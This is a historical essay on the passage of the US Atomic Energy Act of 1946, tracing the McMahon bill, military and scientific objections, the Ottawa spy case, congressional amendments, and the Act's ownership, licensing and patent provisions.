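Some of the restraint came from the senators themselves. McMahon had met Groves beforehand to settle at least one of the questions Groves could answer in public. Connally objected when Millikin asked which countries had the industry to help build a bomb, and Hickenlooper said he trusted Groves's discretion. Time's *The Congress* later described the members as agreed that the country should keep the secret, even though scientists insisted there was none. It said they disagreed only about whether soldiers or civilians should guard it.

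Groves told the senators that radiation had caused relatively few of the casualties in Japan, and that doctors called death from it "a very pleasant way to die". Radiation sickness killed thousands of people who had survived the blast and fire, many of them after weeks of illness. The committee had Condon to advise it, but the Army controlled the medical findings, so the senators could not easily tell when Groves was wrong. A newspaper editorial of the time, in Szilard's press clippings, complained that the University of Rochester had needed Groves's approval to publish a report on the project's medical research. The scientists were allowed to say that they knew how much radiation would kill a person, but not to give the amount.

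### S. 1717 as McMahon introduced it

On 20 December, the last day of the first round of hearings, McMahon introduced S. 1717 as a substitute for the May–Johnson bill. Newman did much of the drafting with Byron Miller, another lawyer from Snyder's office. The President and the Bomb describes this first version as representing the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists, with a strong focus on research and openness.

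The bill gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. It made the government the only owner of fissionable material, so a company or a university could use the material but not own it. McMahon, Groves and Truman largely agreed on government ownership. The bill would have gone further than May–Johnson in replacing private property with public ownership, though few of the people campaigning for civilian control said much about this.

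McMahon differed most from the War Department on information. The May–Johnson bill had left the subject to whatever security rules the commission chose to write. S. 1717 let anyone publish "basic scientific information" but gave the Commission control over the release of "related technical information". Theory counted as basic, and so did the fact that something could be done, but the processes for doing it counted as technical. For example, a scientist could report that plutonium fissions but could not publish the design of a plant for making it.

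The division answered the scientists' main complaint, because a young researcher could read the law and get some idea of what it allowed. The Denver conference had just warned against any legislation that would let the government censor basic science. The division was also consistent with Groves's statement to the committee that other nations could catch up in fundamental science within about two years but would need much longer for the engineering.

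But McMahon had already run into the weakness of the idea while questioning Groves on 29 November. McMahon said he had understood that the Smyth report contained the fundamental science. Groves replied that it gave only what scientists already knew or could easily deduce, and that there was "always the question of what is fundamental". If McMahon meant basic principles, Groves said, the world had known them since 1939. Groves used the word for everything a country would have to learn before it could start developing plants, so the two meanings could differ by years of research. Fermi's measurement for carbon, for example, which physicists had withheld in 1940, was plainly basic science, but it was also the reason the American piles used graphite. The amendments of 1946 removed the distinction.

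The main differences between the two bills were these:

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | S. 1717 as introduced, December 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator running the organisation | Five full-time members |
| Military role | Serving officers eligible for the commission and, in some circumstances, the top staff posts | Civilian commissioners; weapons in civilian custody |
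| Research | Commission's permission needed for work with fissionable material, on its terms | Independent research protected; government owns the fissionable material used in it |
| Secrecy | Commission writes its own security rules | Basic scientific information free; related technical information controlled |
| Patents | Commission holds patents connected with fissionable material | No private patents on producing fissionable material; compulsory licensing for devices that use atomic energy |
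| Penalties | Up to ten years in prison, by most accounts, for breaking security rules | Lighter; Congress added the severe penalties for passing secrets later |

On the May–Johnson fine, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives $10,000, a tenth of the figure in other accounts.

### Truman's letter

McMahon asked the President for his views on the bill. Truman's reply was dated 1 February 1946, and the White House published it the next day. In it, he said that the hearings had given him technical information and a sense of public opinion that he had lacked in October, so he could be more specific than in his first message. The reply sets out five requirements (Truman Library, 1946).

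Truman wanted the commission to consist only of civilians, citing American law since 1870, which had restricted serving officers from holding civil posts. He added that former officers could still be members. The rule concerned a person's current loyalties and chain of command. He also wanted the commissioners to work full time, and he preferred three to McMahon's five because larger groups had proved unwieldy.

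Truman wanted the government alone to own and make fissionable material. He argued that private owners of uranium-235 or plutonium would hold something on which the safety of the whole country depended, and he judged the disadvantages of a government monopoly small compared with that danger. He excluded source materials, such as uranium ore, from the monopoly. Since only the government would make fissionable material, he thought no one should hold private patents on making it.

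Truman wanted private companies to develop machines that used atomic energy, but he worried that whoever held the first important patents could shut everyone else out. He proposed compulsory, non-exclusive licensing, under which a patent's owner would have to let others use the invention in return for a reasonable, government-regulated royalty. The royalty would still give inventors a reason to invent.

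He was less definite about secrecy. He wrote that the law must assure "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and that controls on information must not stifle scientific progress. He did not mention the bill's distinction between basic and technical information, so Congress could later drop it without contradicting him.

Truman's fifth point was that the commission should be ready to carry out any international agreement at once, including one on inspection or on the production of fissionable material. Groves had told the senators that domestic and international control could and should be kept separate. Truman, however, saw a sound domestic law as a step towards an international one, which gave him another reason to want the law passed quickly.

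The letter did not address custody of finished weapons, and it included no way for the Army and Navy to advise the commission or learn what it was doing. The armed services objected most strongly to S. 1717 on these two points.

### The military's case

The committee held hearings on the bill itself from 22 January to 27 February. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists Groves's objections: weak security, too little military presence, civilian custody of the weapons, and full-time commissioners. Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, and James Forrestal, Secretary of the Navy, also wanted the services to have a part in decisions about weapons.

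Groves had given his reasons for tight security in November, when Hickenlooper asked whether the United States could stay ahead of other countries. Groves said that it could do so indefinitely if both sides followed the same rules, but that if the United States published everything and a rival published nothing, the rival would eventually discover something the Americans did not know. This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but S. 1717 did not propose that. It is weaker against publishing basic science, because it leaves out what American scientists lose when they cannot talk to each other, which was the subject of Szilard's evidence.

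The argument over custody was mainly about speed. Groves had told the committee that in an atomic war the country would have to "change from peace to war pretty fast", without waiting for Congress to assemble. If civilians held the bombs, the Army would have to collect them before it could use them. Supporters of civilian custody could answer that a President willing to order an attack could also order the handover. The Act that Congress eventually passed let him direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. It did not settle how long a handover would take, or whether crews could train properly with weapons they did not hold.

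The armed services' strongest argument was for military presence. Under S. 1717, five civilians would have decided what kinds of bomb to develop, and the officers who had to plan for war with those bombs would have had no assured way to learn about them or object. McMahon's supporters wanted to stop the Army from running atomic energy, but they could have done that without keeping it uninformed. Requiring the civilians to consult the services would have met much of the objection without giving an officer a vote.

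Groves returned to the committee in the second half of February, when the hearings were nearly over. He now had to defend his own record on secrecy as well as attack McMahon's bill. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts his testimony that every security measure in the Manhattan Project followed written instructions from Roosevelt, reinforced by spoken orders from Roosevelt and General Marshall.

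## Spy news, amendments and passage, February to August 1946

The White House published Truman's letter to McMahon on 2 February. In it Truman (1946) asked for a law "with utmost speed", partly because international questions depended on it. *Liminal 1946* notes that the United Nations had created its own Atomic Energy Commission in January. The United States would soon have to bring a policy to that commission. On the evening of 3 February, the columnist Drew Pearson told his radio audience that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring in Ottawa. The Senate committee still had more than three weeks of hearings to hold before it rewrote S. 1717 in private sessions.

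### The Ottawa case

The story began in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with papers about Soviet agents in Canada. Canadian Press' *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)* (1946), a set of newspaper dispatches, describes three or four men searching his apartment while he hid in another and a neighbour called the police. The Canadian, American and British governments then consulted in secret for months. According to Legion Magazine, the FBI probably gave Pearson the story, though more recent work in British records suggests that the British security services did.

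Canada announced its first detentions on 15 February. Three days later, the *Pittsburgh Press* reported that General Groves had complained that the United States had lost more security on the bomb in the past four weeks than in the whole war. He would not say how, but other Army sources blamed loose talk by people who had worked on the project and testimony before McMahon's committee. They said that witnesses could not argue their views without letting technical information slip, and that the Espionage Act, the main federal law against passing on defence secrets, was too weak to stop the leaks.

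The hearings on S. 1717 had opened on 22 January, almost exactly four weeks earlier. The committee's defenders angrily denied the charge. They pointed out that McMahon's staff had repeatedly warned witnesses about confidential matters, that senators had saved technical questions for closed sessions, and that the printed testimony contained nothing new. The denial is plausible, since Groves had spent much of November declining to answer in public. But senators who had been judging the Army's secrecy now had to defend their own handling of secrets.

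No one in the public argument knew much about what the spies had taken. The Canadian government denied that atomic information was involved. Pearson insisted that it was, and added that a Russian agent had sailed from Seattle with a suitcase of it. He was right that the spies had passed on atomic information. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the wartime atomic laboratory in Montreal, had given Soviet intelligence a report on the work and small samples of uranium. He had also visited the Chicago laboratory. British police arrested him in March, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. On 14 June, two weeks after the Senate passed its bill, the American military attaché in Ottawa was still asking Canadian military intelligence whether the Soviet Union had obtained uranium-235, plutonium or drawings of a bomb.

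The case was weak evidence of a gap in American law. Nunn May was a British subject who handed over his material in Canada in 1945, before any senator had held a hearing, and Britain could punish him under an existing law. The case did hurt the scientists' claim that there was no secret to guard, because the Soviet Union had evidently thought reports and samples worth stealing. But it also fitted their prediction that secrecy would not last long. Speakers at a London conference on science and welfare blamed the affair partly on the failure to share scientific knowledge. Most of the senators concluded instead that the United States should guard its knowledge more closely.

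### Vandenberg's liaison board

Time's *All Over Again* reports that by March the committee members had tentatively agreed on a bill of McMahon's and thought they "had something just about nailed down". But Vandenberg then proposed adding a military liaison board, and the committee accepted his proposal with only McMahon voting against it.

This first version of the Vandenberg amendment would have required the Commission to consult the board on every atomic matter that the board considered relevant to the common defence and security. The board could inform itself about any matter the Commission was considering and make written recommendations. If it thought a decision endangered the country, it could appeal to the President.

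Vandenberg could fairly say that the amendment gave the Army and Navy no seat on the Commission, no vote and no veto. The President, a civilian, would settle any dispute. The amendment also answered the armed services' best objection to S. 1717, that it left their officers uninformed. Patterson and Forrestal had made that argument without relying on the Gouzenko spy case.

The amendment's scope was a problem because the board would have decided for itself which matters concerned security, and almost anything in atomic energy could. Groves had explained to the senators that peaceful and military work used the same materials and plants. By that reasoning, officers could have claimed an interest in the design of a power station, a shipment of radioactive material to a hospital or the publication of a physics paper. The commissioners would have kept the right to decide, but a second body would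 have looked over every file and could have taken any dispute to the White House. A cautious commission might have started clearing decisions with the board in advance to avoid such disputes.

McMahon took the dispute to the public. The scientists' federation and the civic groups that had campaigned against May–Johnson resumed their work, now coordinated by the Emergency Conference, and thousands of letters against the amendment reached the committee. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, warned that the amendment could lead to "military fascism". His warning was wildly exaggerated, since the Commission would have stayed civilian and the President could have overruled the board at any time. The campaign was still effective, because it made it politically risky to support a change that ten senators had treated as a sensible precaution.

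In early April Vandenberg agreed to a narrower version, and the committee adopted it. The board became the Military Liaison Committee. The Commission had to consult it only on military applications, which the clause listed as making, using and storing bombs, allotting fissionable material for military research, and controlling information about weapons. Under the clause that became law, the liaison committee's complaints went first to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and reached the President only if one of them agreed. Both secretaries were civilians, so officers could no longer take a dispute to the White House without the support of a civilian superior.

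The revised amendment kept one weakness of the first version, because it still let the liaison committee, rather than the Commission, decide which matters related to military applications. The list of examples made it harder to stretch the term to cover a hospital shipment, but the committee could still easily apply it to the production of plutonium for a reactor. Even so, this is the clearest case in the bill's history of a public campaign changing the text. The protest left the amendment in place but reduced a general power of review to something close to what the Army and Navy had shown they needed.

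### The committee's report and the Senate's vote

The committee finished in April, after what Time called "one last hot wrangle" over whether the commissioners should be civilians or military men. Some senators still wanted officers in those posts, even though the bill already included the liaison committee, but they lost and all five posts stayed civilian.

McMahon submitted the bill to the Senate on 19 April with a 125-page report, which the government sold for twenty cents (McMahon, 1946, *Atomic energy act of 1946*). Its appendix, meant to educate readers, included an article on atomic energy by Condon (the committee's scientific adviser), a reading list, British statements about the bomb, and the joint declaration that Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had issued in November 1945. The declaration promised to share information on industrial uses of atomic energy once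 the world had effective safeguards against its use in weapons, and the Senate's bill contained a similar clause.

The reported bill also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Commission. Vandenberg had wanted a joint committee since September 1945, but this one would be permanent, with nine members from each chamber. It answered part of the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists' complaint about the May–Johnson bill, that an atomic commission could use its own security rules to hide its mistakes.

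The committee abandoned the distinction McMahon had drawn in December between "basic scientific" and "related technical" information. The bill now put nearly all information about weapons, fissionable material and atomic power into one category, restricted data, which stayed secret until the Commission released it. The spy news made this change much easier to pass, because after February the senators were unwilling to resolve doubts in favour of publication, but it was not the only cause. Groves had shown McMahon in November that nobody could say exactly where "fundamental" science stopped, and the bill's supporters had found no good answer.

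The patent rules changed less. The Senate kept the approach of McMahon's first draft, which Truman had endorsed, and extended the draft's ban on private patents to inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

The Senate then set the bill aside for six weeks while it dealt with strikes and a large loan to Britain. It passed S. 1717 on 1 June by voice vote, with no recorded opposition. The senators most likely to fight the bill had already argued over it in committee. Johnson, whose name was on the War Department's bill, sat on the committee that rewrote McMahon's, and Vandenberg had secured his amendment.

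### The House

In the House the bill went to Andrew May's Military Affairs Committee, which held hearings from 11 to 26 June, far longer than it had given the War Department's bill. Secretary of War Patterson accepted the Senate's version, so the Army was no longer openly leading the opposition. Instead, members of the House demanded more military control than Patterson was asking for.

The committee sent the bill to the full House on 10 July, with May's *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946) as its report. A major bill then normally needs a resolution from the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate and can kill a bill by doing nothing. *Consideration of S. 1717* (Sabath, 1946) brought that resolution to the floor on 13 July. The delay could have killed the bill, because Congress was about to adjourn for the year and any bill that had not passed would have to start again in a new Congress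 after the November election.

In July the staff of the House Committee on Un-American Activities circulated a report questioning the loyalty of the scientists' societies at Oak Ridge, partly because they favoured international control. These societies were among the groups that had campaigned hardest for civilian control at home, so members who disliked the bill could now treat its best-known supporters as a security problem.

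The House amended the bill heavily before passing it, on four main subjects:

- *Military members.* The House wanted a representative of the armed services on the Commission itself, as Time reported. It also required an officer to head the Division of Military Application, the part of the Commission's staff that would develop and test weapons.
- *Patents.* The House replaced the Senate's section with rules closer to ordinary patent law. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, lists the American Bar Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the House's own patents committee among the objectors to the Senate's section, and some critics called it socialistic.
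- *Sharing with other countries.* Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that the Senate's clause on industrial information amounted to an advance promise to give away industrial secrets. The House struck it out by 99 votes to 94, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), a dispatch in a New Zealand newspaper.
- *Security.* The House was also the probable source of the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, and of the rule that the FBI must investigate people before they worked for the Commission or saw restricted data.

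The origin of the security clauses is harder to trace than that of the others. *The President and the Bomb* lists the heavy punishments among "last-minute changes" that thwarted some of the scientists' aims. That timing fits the House in July much better than the Senate committee in April. The FBI rule reflects the same worry about disloyal insiders.

Only 193 members, fewer than half the House, voted on Elston's amendment, and a switch by three of them would have reversed the result. The House did not record names in votes on such amendments at that time, so a member could weaken the promise to other countries without having to defend it later. The whole bill passed by 265 to 79 in a recorded vote on 20 July, so many members who had wanted a harsher law clearly preferred this one to none.

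### The conference

The House and Senate now had different bills and less than two weeks to agree on one. Atomic Archive says that the conference committee eliminated most of the substantive amendments. That is accurate for the amendments on patents and on who would run atomic energy, but the House kept much more of what it wanted on secrecy.

Vandenberg led the senators in refusing a military commissioner, and the House gave way. His amendment had provoked the warning about military fascism four months earlier, but his refusal in July supports his claim that he had wanted the armed services to be informed and heard, not to run the Commission. The House kept its smaller demand, that an officer head the Division of Military Application. The officer would work for the five civilian commissioners but would be in charge of the work that mattered most to the Army and Navy.

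The senators won outright on patents, and much of the credit went to Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican who spoke for ninety minutes in defence of the Senate's section. In *A Law Is Passed*, Miller (1948) wrote approvingly that Millikin had studied the House's objections and decided that only the Senate section could protect the secrecy in the rest of the bill while serving the public interest in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense". Miller had helped to draft S. 1717, so he was not a neutral judge, but the reasoning is coherent. Because a patent publishes a description of an invention, ordinary patents on atomic processes would have worked against the secrecy rules. They would also have given private owners rights over technology that the public had paid for.

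Atomic Insights offers a less flattering explanation, that Millikin stood to gain if atomic power came slowly. He had been president of an oil company before entering the Senate, and he had a share in oil-shale claims. The blog concedes that none of his opponents accused him of this at the time. His business interests show only a possible motive. They also don't explain why the other senators in the conference agreed with him, or why Truman, who had no oil-shale interests, had asked for most of the same rules in February.

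The Act forbids any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declares, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards exist. The House won more than the removal of a promise in the Senate's bill, which had treated sharing as a goal that would follow safeguards. Elston's five-vote win therefore had large consequences for Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the bomb.

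The death penalty and the FBI investigations also stayed in the bill. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Even so, the penalties were far harsher than those in the May–Johnson bill. According to Gosling, the scientists had found those earlier penalties particularly onerous.

The conferees quickly produced a thirteen-page report, May's *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), dated 25 July. Both chambers accepted it the next day, according to AIP, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August. Congress adjourned on 2 August.

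### "Terrible but not as bad as it might have been"

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, had just been in Washington with George Valley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lobby for complete civilian control. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* that the law gave only the appearance of civilian control and that the military would still have a very strong influence on the five commissioners. He objected to the liaison committee, the strict security rules, and the clause that let the armed services keep producing atomic weapons if the President approved.

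Furry also complained that the Commission had to give all its information to the liaison committee, which did not have to open its own files in return. He overstated this. The Act required the Commission to report to the committee about military applications, but it also required the committee to keep the Commission informed of the War and Navy Departments' atomic activities. That duty was weaker than a requirement to open files, and officers might interpret it narrowly.

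His better point was that "a great deal depends on the President's appointments". Much the same had been true of the May–Johnson bill, but that bill would have allowed a President to put an officer in charge of the whole organisation. Under the Act, he could at worst appoint five civilians who deferred to the Army.

The scientists got most of what they wanted on the structure of the Commission. But the rules on information were more restrictive than McMahon's first draft had led them to hope, and the penalties were harsher than those in the War Department's bill, which they had organised to defeat. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) opens by acknowledging that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined", which gave its critics a reason to expect later amendments.

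### Argument, alarm and bargaining

The liaison committee was created because the armed services had made a sound case for being consulted, on grounds unrelated to spies. Alarm over the spy news probably explains why the first version was so broad and why it passed the Senate committee so easily in March. The final version came from bargaining after the public objected, when Vandenberg had to find wording that both the scientists' allies and the War Department would accept.

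The patent rules also resulted mostly from argument. Their supporters gave much the same reasons in December, February and July, while the news changed.

Congress seems to have written the security clauses out of alarm, because they fit the danger poorly. Nunn May had worked for the British in Canada, so a rule that the FBI investigate the Commission's employees would not have applied to him. The death penalty probably would not have deterred people who spied out of conviction and did not expect to be caught. A more careful Congress might have asked how a British scientist in Montreal came to visit laboratories in Chicago, and what terms should govern such visits. The ban on exchanging information with other countries came closer to addressing this, but Elston defended it as protection for American industry.

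The requirement that a military officer head the Division of Military Application was little more than a compromise. The Commission could have chosen an officer without being required to if it wanted military experience, but the requirement gave the House a concession after its defeat over the commissioners.

### The calendar

Truman had asked Congress on 3 October 1945 to act quickly. He signed the law 302 days later, which was 224 days after McMahon introduced S. 1717.

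| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1945 | Truman's message to Congress | – |
| 20 December | McMahon introduces S. 1717 | 78 |
| 19 April 1946 | Senate committee reports the bill | 120 |
| 1 June | Senate passes it by voice vote | 43 |
| 10 July | House committee reports it | 39 |
| 20 July | House passes it, 265 to 79 | 10 |
| 25 July | Conference report | 5 |
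| 26 July | Both chambers accept the report | 1 |
| 1 August | Truman signs | 6 |

The Senate committee had the bill for more than half of the 224 days and did most of the careful work, on the liaison clause, the Joint Committee and the rules on ownership. With adjournment approaching, the House and the conference settled the provisions on the death penalty, the FBI's role and the ban on sharing industrial information in a little over two weeks.

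The delay also hurt the scientists who had fought for it. In October 1945 they needed time to stop a bill they thought dangerous, and the extra months gave them a civilian commission. But because of the delay, Congress was still deciding how much atomic science to keep secret when Pearson went on the air.

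## The government monopoly and its licences

Congress spent most of 1946 arguing about the military's role, espionage and secrecy, and barely changed the economic core of McMahon's bill. *Atomic Power*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch written the day after the Senate vote, accurately described the bill as a "Government monopoly" over the production and use of fissionable material. The Act let Americans own uranium mines but made the Commission the sole owner of plutonium.

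The controls became stricter the closer a material or machine came to a bomb. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had done much of the drafting, wrote a year later in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that the Act tried to give each activity "a control no more drastic than its character requires".

### What the Commission owned

Section 5 made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, with compensation for any previous owner. Fissionable material meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the 235 isotope, and anything else that the Commission found able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The Commission could distribute the material to laboratories, hospitals and licensed users, but kept title to it. After a sixty-day grace period, holding or transferring the material without permission was a crime. So was importing or exporting it, or taking part,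 even indirectly, in making it abroad.

Section 4 made the Commission the only lawful producer of fissionable material and the owner of nearly every facility that could produce it. "Produce" covered both routes to a bomb: separating uranium-235 from natural uranium and creating new material such as plutonium in a pile. A "facility" could be a whole factory or a single important part designed especially for one.

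In July 1945 Conant had asked for a measurable limit below which university laboratories could work freely, but Congress gave them an exemption without a number. A private owner could keep a production facility if it was useful for research and if, in the Commission's opinion, it could not make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". A university could probably have owned a pile like Fermi's first, which ran at half a watt. Carl Durham, a North Carolina Democrat, told the House on 17 July 1946 that the Hanford piles released about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat for every pound of plutonium they made (Congressional Record, 1946). At that rate Fermi's pile would have needed more than two million years to make a pound.

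The Act's definition of a "person" included federal agencies, so these prohibitions applied to the Army as well as to companies. Under section 6, the Commission could research weapons on its own authority, but it could make bombs only with the President's express consent, obtained at least once a year. The President also had to decide every year how much fissionable material to produce. He could authorise the armed forces to make weapons themselves, under the clause that had worried Wendell Furry.

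People who wilfully broke the rules on plants, fissionable material or weapons risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If they meant to injure the United States, they could face the death penalty, as could people who passed secrets.

The Commission owned the plants but kept the Manhattan Project's system of contractors to run most of them (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and General Electric ran Hanford. Section 4 allowed this as long as the contractors reported regularly, submitted to frequent inspections, and did not subcontract without permission. Hiring thousands of scientists and engineers directly would have caused long delays, and none of the commissioners strongly wanted to do it. The contracts were also the only practical way for private industry to learn the technology, so the monopoly gave a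 few large firms business and training that their competitors could not get.

### The three licences

Companies outside the contractor system needed a licence for most dealings with atomic energy. The Act created three kinds of licence for different stages of the industry.

| Section | What needed a licence | What was exempt | What the Commission had to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(e) | Making, transferring or acquiring a facility that could produce fissionable material | Research and development in the United States | Restricting the spread of such facilities |
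| 5(b) | Transferring, receiving or exporting source material after it left the ground | Quantities the Commission thought unimportant | Its own supply of uranium, the national welfare and security |
| 7 | Using fissionable material or atomic energy, or making or exporting devices that did so | Research and development, medical therapy, and the Commission's weapons work | Safety, security, competition, and whether the use justified the material it consumed |

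The 4(e) licence mattered mainly to manufacturers. A company that built equipment for a diffusion plant needed one even if the Commission was its only customer.

The rules for source material were looser, because uranium ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb and the Commission wanted people to look for it. Prospectors needed no licence to search for ore or dig it up, but anyone who sold or shipped it did. The Commission could guarantee prices to encourage mining, and it could not demand reports on small quantities if that would discourage prospectors. It could take ore or land by compulsion, and its staff could inspect a deposit without the owner's consent, although they needed consent to explore. The government reserved all uranium and thorium on public land, subject to existing claims. It would pay a miner who found some there for the work, plus a profit, but not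 for the value of the ore in the ground.

The Act gave research the most freedom. Scientists needed no licence to build or use experimental equipment, and the Commission was directed to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research". The Act defined research and development broadly enough to include building and testing models to demonstrate a practical use, so companies could benefit as well as universities. But no applicant could receive enough material for a bomb. The Commission had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards, and it had to inspect any research that produced fissionable material. The research exemption did not cover source material, so a physicist who wanted several tons of uranium for a pile still needed a licence to receive it.

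A similar exception let hospitals use fissionable material for treatment without a section 7 licence. The Commission could also distribute by-product materials, such as substances made radioactive in a pile, with priority for medicine and research.

### The report-and-wait rule

Section 7 was meant for civilian industry, but Congress did not let the Commission open that industry on its own. When the Commission decided that a civilian use had become practical, it had to send the President a report that set out the facts, estimated the "social, political, economic, and international effects" of the use, and recommended any new laws. The President then sent the report to Congress with his own recommendations. The Commission could not license that use until Congress had been in session for ninety days after receiving the report.

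Days when either chamber had adjourned for more than a short break did not count towards the ninety, so the wait could be much longer than three months. If the Commission had filed a report when Congress adjourned on 2 August 1946, the count would not have begun until the new Congress met in January 1947, and the Commission could not have issued the first licence before April.

Congress did not have to approve the report. If Congress did nothing, the Commission could start issuing licences, and Congress could stop that only by passing a law, which the President could veto. The rule therefore gave members time and information but no new power. It applied to each new kind of use, not to each applicant. Its weakness was that the Commission had to report only when it thought a use was practical, so a cautious Commission could keep an industry closed by not reaching that opinion.

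After the waiting period, the Commission had to offer non-exclusive licences to qualified applicants. It could revoke a licence. Licensees had to share technical information that would help others to enter the field. If a licence might help to create or preserve a monopoly, the Commission had to consult the Attorney General and then refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

This anti-monopoly clause applied to licences but not to the production contracts, under which companies were already gaining experience that their rivals could not get. General Electric did not have to pass any test of competition to run Hanford. The clause could have kept one company from dominating a future market in licensed machines, but it did little about the head start the contractors would have in that market.

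### A power company in 1947

Suppose that in 1947 an electricity company wanted to build a power station around a uranium pile. The pile would give off 100,000 kilowatts of heat, enough for perhaps 25,000 kilowatts of electricity. The company had the money and had no interest in bombs. The law would have affected each stage of its plan:

1. *Buying uranium.* Natural uranium is a source material, so both the seller and the company needed a licence under section 5(b). The Commission could grant one, but it was short of uranium for weapons and could refuse for that reason.
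2. *Building the pile.* Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel would turn into plutonium. That made the power station a facility for producing fissionable material, whatever its owners wanted from it, and the manufacturer needed a licence under section 4(e).
3. *Owning it.* Private owners could keep only research facilities too small to supply a bomb. At Durham's rate for Hanford, this pile would make a pound of plutonium about every four days. In roughly two months it would make as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained, about fourteen pounds. The Commission would have to own it.
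4. *Running it.* The company needed a section 7 licence to use atomic energy. But section 7(a) barred any such licence if the activity also produced fissionable material, with exceptions only for research and for the arrangements in section 4.
5. *Waiting for Congress.* Even without that bar, the Commission would first have had to find that atomic power was practical, report on it and wait out the ninety days.

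Either the ownership rule or the bar in section 7(a) would have been enough to end the project, no matter how trustworthy the company was or how many inspectors it would admit.

The company could not have avoided making plutonium by using nearly pure uranium-235 as fuel. The Act did not let the Commission give any applicant enough fissionable material for a bomb, and this station would have consumed nearly ninety pounds of uranium-235 a year, several times the amount British physicists had thought a bomb needed. Even highly enriched uranium contains some uranium-238, so it would still have made a little plutonium, and section 7(a) had no minimum quantity. Thorium would not have helped either, because in a reactor it turns into uranium-233, which also fissions and which the Commission could therefore declare to be fissionable material.

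The company could still have worked for the Commission as a contractor or built a small experimental reactor. It could also have bought power, because section 7(d) let the Commission sell energy from its own production plants to utilities, under contracts that kept the resale price reasonable. That clause treated electricity as a by-product of making plutonium. At Hanford, as Durham told the House, the heat went into the Columbia River.

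Few companies were ready to build a power station in 1947, so at first the law stopped very little. That October David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, told businessmen in Detroit that atomic power was far in the future. The first serious offer came in 1950, when Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed that his firm design, build and operate reactors at its own expense. The reactors would make electricity and plutonium, and Monsanto would sell the plutonium to the government. The Commission's staff recommended only that Monsanto be allowed to study the existing reactor programme.

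Monsanto's offer is good evidence that the Act was holding back a willing investor, but weaker evidence that private atomic power would have flourished without it, because Thomas expected the electricity to cost too much to compete by itself and needed the government to buy the plutonium. Cost was still a problem in 1953, when the Commission agreed to pay for a demonstration reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Mazuzan and Walker report that it cost more than private industry was prepared to commit. In keeping with the 1946 rules, the Commission owned the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and generating equipment, operated the plant and paid the Commission for the steam. Congress opened reactor ownership to private companies in 1954.

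### Patents and compensation

Ordinary patents would have undermined the Act's secrecy rules, because a patent makes the design public.

Robert Lavender, a retired Navy captain who had been the chief patent adviser to Bush's wartime research office, told McMahon's committee that the government had filed patent applications covering every detail of the project, including the bomb itself, and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. McMahon asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb. Lavender replied that other people would apply once the bomb had gone off, and he wanted the government to have filed first. His answer made sense as patent practice, but the senators were more worried that the Patent Office held a full set of designs.

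Section 11 replaced this system with rules that depended on what an invention was used for.

The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked any that already existed. An inventor had to send the Commission a full description of such an invention within sixty days, unless a patent application already contained one, and could ask for an award.

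Many inventions had other uses too. Newman and Miller give the example of high-vacuum pumps, which were used to separate isotopes at Oak Ridge but also in ordinary industry. The owner of a pump patent kept it for industrial uses and lost it wherever the pump helped to make fissionable material. The rule was broad enough to cover a hammer or a stepladder used in production. Newman and Miller thought it would matter less in practice, because the Commission would usually buy from the patent's owner.

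Patents did not restrict research either. A laboratory could build its own copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and use it for nuclear experiments without paying. But it could not sell copies to other laboratories.

Inventors could still patent civilian devices, such as a small reactor to drive a ship. But the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if others needed the invention to develop atomic energy. Anyone with a section 7 licence could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them. If the licensee and the patent owner could not agree on the royalty, the Commission set it. Truman had asked for this compulsory licensing in February.

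The drafters made one obvious mistake with compulsory patent licensing. Only people with section 7 licences could use it, and Congress had exempted medical therapy from section 7 to help doctors. As a result, the inventor of an atomic treatment for cancer could charge whatever patients would pay, rather than the regulated royalty that the inventor of an atomic battery had to accept. The Commission's only remedy was to take the patent and compensate the owner.

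Section 13 promised "just compensation" for property that the government took under the rules on materials and patents. The Commission decided the amount. An owner who thought it too low received half at once and could still sue for the rest in the Court of Claims or a federal district court. Disputes over royalties and inventors' awards went to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia. According to Newman and Miller, using one court would let its judges learn the subject and limit the number of people who saw secret material.

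Setting a price for an invention was the hard part. The Commission had to consider how new, useful and important it was, and how much of the research the government had paid for. Sales would normally show what an invention was worth, but the Act had often banned them. Newman and Miller, who generally admired section 11, thought it "would tax the powers of a corps of clairvoyants" to work out the profits those sales would have made.

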